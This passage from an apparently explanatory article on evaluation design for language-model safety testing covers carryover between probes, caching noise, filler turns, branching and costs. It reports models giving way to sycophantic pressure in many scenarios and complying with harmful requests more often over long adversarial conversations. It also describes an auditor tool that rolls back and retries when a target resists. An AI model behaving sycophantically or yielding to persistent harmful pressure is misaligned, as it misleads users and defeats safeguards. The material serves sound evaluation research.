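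The remaining variation is larger for borderline answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences barely affect tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating each probe many times averages out most of this variation, as long as server conditions don't differ systematically between probes.

A server's cache can also let one conversation affect another. To save time, the server stores its calculations for text it has processed and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared reusing these calculations with redoing them, in tasks where a model makes about ten requests in a row. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outputs differed in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched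 exactly.

These percentages can be high even when the initial differences are small, because a small early difference can change everything the model writes afterwards. In single-turn maths problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. The experiment didn't measure refusals. For an evaluator estimating rates, the cache probably adds more noise than bias, and randomising the order in which the separate conversations run is a sensible precaution.

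### Filler turns

An evaluator who wants to keep everything in one conversation might put unrelated questions between the probes, hoping to dilute the influence of earlier turns. Two of Temkit's experiments seem to test this.

In one test, Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgements with 50 factual questions and their answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" Two small models then judged the same 21 pieces of code. The table shows how far their average answers moved from the fresh-context rate.

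| Fifty earlier turns | GPT-4.1 Nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements, evenly split between "yes" and "no" | 30 points | 45 points |
| Factual questions | 5 points | 18 points |

Factual questions disturbed the answers less. With only 21 items, the 5-point shift for GPT-4.1 Nano could be due to chance, but the 18-point shift for Llama is too large to be explained that way.

In this experiment, the factual questions replaced the judgements and never followed them in the same conversation, so it can't show whether factual questions wash out an influence that is already there.

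Temkit's placement experiment comes closer to testing washout, because in one arrangement 45 evenly split judgements separated the five mostly negative ones from the test item. The shift was about as large as when the five came right before the test item, so at face value the filler removed almost none of the effect.

But evenly split judgements shift answers by themselves, so they could account for the whole shift in both arrangements. The five negative judgements may have washed out completely or never had any effect.

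A proper test needs four kinds of conversation. Here is an invented example in which B is the question about the hidden mistake and A is the lock-picking request:

| Conversation | Rate for B |
|---|---|
| B alone | 50% |
| A, then B | 40% |
| Filler, then B | 45% |
| A, filler, then B | 44% |

Without filler, A lowers the rate for B by 10 points. With filler, A lowers it by only one point, from 45% to 44%, so the filler removes most of the carryover from A. The measured rate is still six points below the fresh-context rate because the filler itself also lowers the rate. The difference between two probes would stay the same only if the filler shifted both rates equally, which is another symmetry assumption.

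Evaluators shouldn't assume that harmless filler has a small effect on refusals. A single harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models Jordan tested. That question was on the same topic as the request. Unrelated filler might have less effect, but the only way to find out is to compare it with a fresh context. Evaluators who can run that comparison can usually just use fresh contexts instead of filler.

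As a compromise for large batches, Temkit suggests using fresh contexts only for items where the model's first-token probabilities show that it is unsure. This saves less than it appears to, because earlier turns can change those probabilities too. The evaluator therefore has to read them in a fresh context, and for a yes-or-no question that call already provides the answer.

### Returning to an earlier turn

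Sometimes the evaluator wants a conversation before the probe, but not the other probes. Suppose a user has spent ten turns getting help with moving house. The evaluator can save that conversation and make two copies, then end one with the request about the locked filing cabinet and the other with the question about the hidden mistake. With this method, called branching, both probes follow the same history. Neither probe follows the other, so there is no probe order to counterbalance.

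When each request includes the whole conversation history, an evaluator can branch without any special feature by resending the saved turns with a different last message. The model receives no sign that another branch exists.

Rates measured from the branches describe the model after the history they share. If the model helps with the lock in 45% of branches and 20% of fresh contexts, both figures are correct, because they measure the model under different conditions. The difference between the two probes also depends on that history, and could be different after a conversation about burglary.

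A single saved history isn't enough, because the model's replies in it are one sample from many possible ones. In Jordan's experiment, Opus 5 complied with the smaller request far less often when it had fully refused the larger one. If an evaluator saved only one conversation, every branch would contain the same refusal or the same answer. It is better to generate many histories and branch every probe from each.

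Petri's auditor model can also return the conversation to an earlier turn. Anthropic lists rollback among the auditor's actions, alongside sending messages and inventing tool results, and Meridian Labs enables it by default in the current version. A rollback removes the later turns from the target's conversation, including any remarks the target made in them about suspecting a test, so those turns no longer influence the target.

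The auditor, however, can use what it learned from the abandoned turns. According to Meridian Labs, in one built-in scenario the auditor rolls the conversation back when the target resists, and can then try a different approach. This helps show whether a model can fail, but not how often it does. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of making the model fail, at least one of five attempts would do so 67% of the time. An evaluator who wants a failure rate should choose the branches in advance and count all of them.

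### What each option costs

The compute each method needs depends on how much text the model has to process again. Suppose an evaluation has a 500-token system prompt and ten 100-token probes, each with a 300-token reply. The filler in the table is five 50-token exchanges between consecutive probes, which the evaluator writes in advance. The branches start from a ten-turn history whose messages and replies are as long as the probes and their replies.

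| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | 10 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| One shared conversation | 10 | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| One shared conversation with filler | 10 | 35,250 | 3,000 |
| Ten branches from one history | 20 | 70,000 | 6,000 |

Fresh contexts are the cheapest option here because they contain no earlier turns to reprocess, and a server can cache the system prompt they share. Temkit's claim that they cost more because they lose the benefit of caching is only partly true. Caching does save a lot in long conversations, and *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study of AI agents in which it cut costs by 41% to 80%, but most of that saving comes from not reprocessing earlier turns. Even if cached text were free, the model would have to read the ten probes and write the ten answers in either design.

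Caching helps branching more, since every branch begins with the same long history. The number of branches becomes a problem only when the evaluator branches at every turn. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, generated two versions of each message from both the user and the model. After 11 steps they had 2,048 conversations and could not practically go further. Branching only at the final turn adds one call per probe.

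### Why one model doesn't need to be its own control

Crossover trials need fewer patients, which is a large benefit in Parkinson's disease, where recruitment problems stop 30% of trials from finishing. An evaluator who can rerun the same model at will doesn't have a shortage of subjects.

Testing one model is like running an N-of-1 trial, in which a single patient alternates repeatedly between treatments. The sample size is the number of measurements rather than the number of patients. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026) note in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* that researchers recommend this design for treatments that act quickly, wash out quickly and leave no carryover. A probe in a fresh context meets those conditions better than most treatments do, so a model can act as its own control, with each probe run in a separate conversation.

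Pairing the probes improves precision when the evaluator uses branching. Histories differ much as patients do, and running both probes after the same history removes some of that variation from the comparison. If the answers to the two probes have a correlation of 0.3 across histories, the evaluator needs about 30% fewer branches than if each probe had its own set of histories. Because the branches are separate, there is no carryover between the probes.

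### When carryover is what the evaluator wants to measure

Although this section has so far treated carryover as an error, for some risks it is the behaviour the evaluator needs to observe, and a fresh context would remove it.

Sycophancy is a good example, because a user who disagrees with a model often keeps arguing. In the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, a model plays such a user over five messages, adapting to each reply. Eight recent models showed sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the 390 scenarios designed to test for it. A judge model quoted the sentence that showed each failure most clearly, and 94% of those sentences came after the first reply, or 99% for the most severe failures.

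The 94% should be compared with a baseline of 80%, the share that would come after the first reply if the clearest failure were equally likely to be in any of the five. Some of the excess follows from the definitions, since a model can't give way to pressure before the user has applied any. The clearest failure also isn't necessarily the earliest. Later messages were often pushier, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the accumulated conversation from that of a more insistent last message. It is still strong evidence that testing only the first reply would miss most of the sycophancy in these conversations.

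Evaluators also need to repeat this kind of test. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 of the sycophancy scenarios three times with three of the models, each model's overall failure rate varied by only 3 to 5 points. But 49% to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict all three times, so one conversation is weak evidence of how a model handles a particular scenario.

Salmani and Lewis studied much longer conversations, in which a simulated user kept pursuing one of two harmful requests. Three open-weight models gave safe first replies 85% to 100% of the time. By the 51st reply, this had fallen to between 15% and 44%, a decline that only a test of the whole conversation could have found.

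The experiment doesn't show that length alone caused the decline. As Salmani and Lewis point out, the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies all changed together. The rest of the conversation may also have influenced the classifier that labelled the replies. Branching could help separate the causes. An evaluator could ask the same question after 1, 10 and 50 turns of persistent pressure, and again after harmless conversations of the same lengths. If the rates fell equally in both, length would be the more likely cause.

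Counterbalancing has no role in tests like these. A user's tenth attempt to persuade a model makes sense only after the first nine, so moving it to the start would change what is being tested.

### Matching the design to the question

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| How often the model does something when a user simply asks | Fresh contexts |
| Which of two requests it is more likely to help with | Fresh contexts for both |
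| How it responds after an ordinary long conversation | Branches from many saved histories |
| Whether one exchange changes a later answer | The later probe alone and after that exchange |
| Whether it gives way under continued pressure | Whole conversations, each run several times |

Counterbalancing is still useful when the evaluator can't clear the information left by earlier tests. This could be because a product's memory feature can't be turned off, or because an agent has to keep working in the same live environment. A doctor whose patient can't stop taking warfarin has a similar problem, but the evaluator also has no half-life from which to work out how long to wait.
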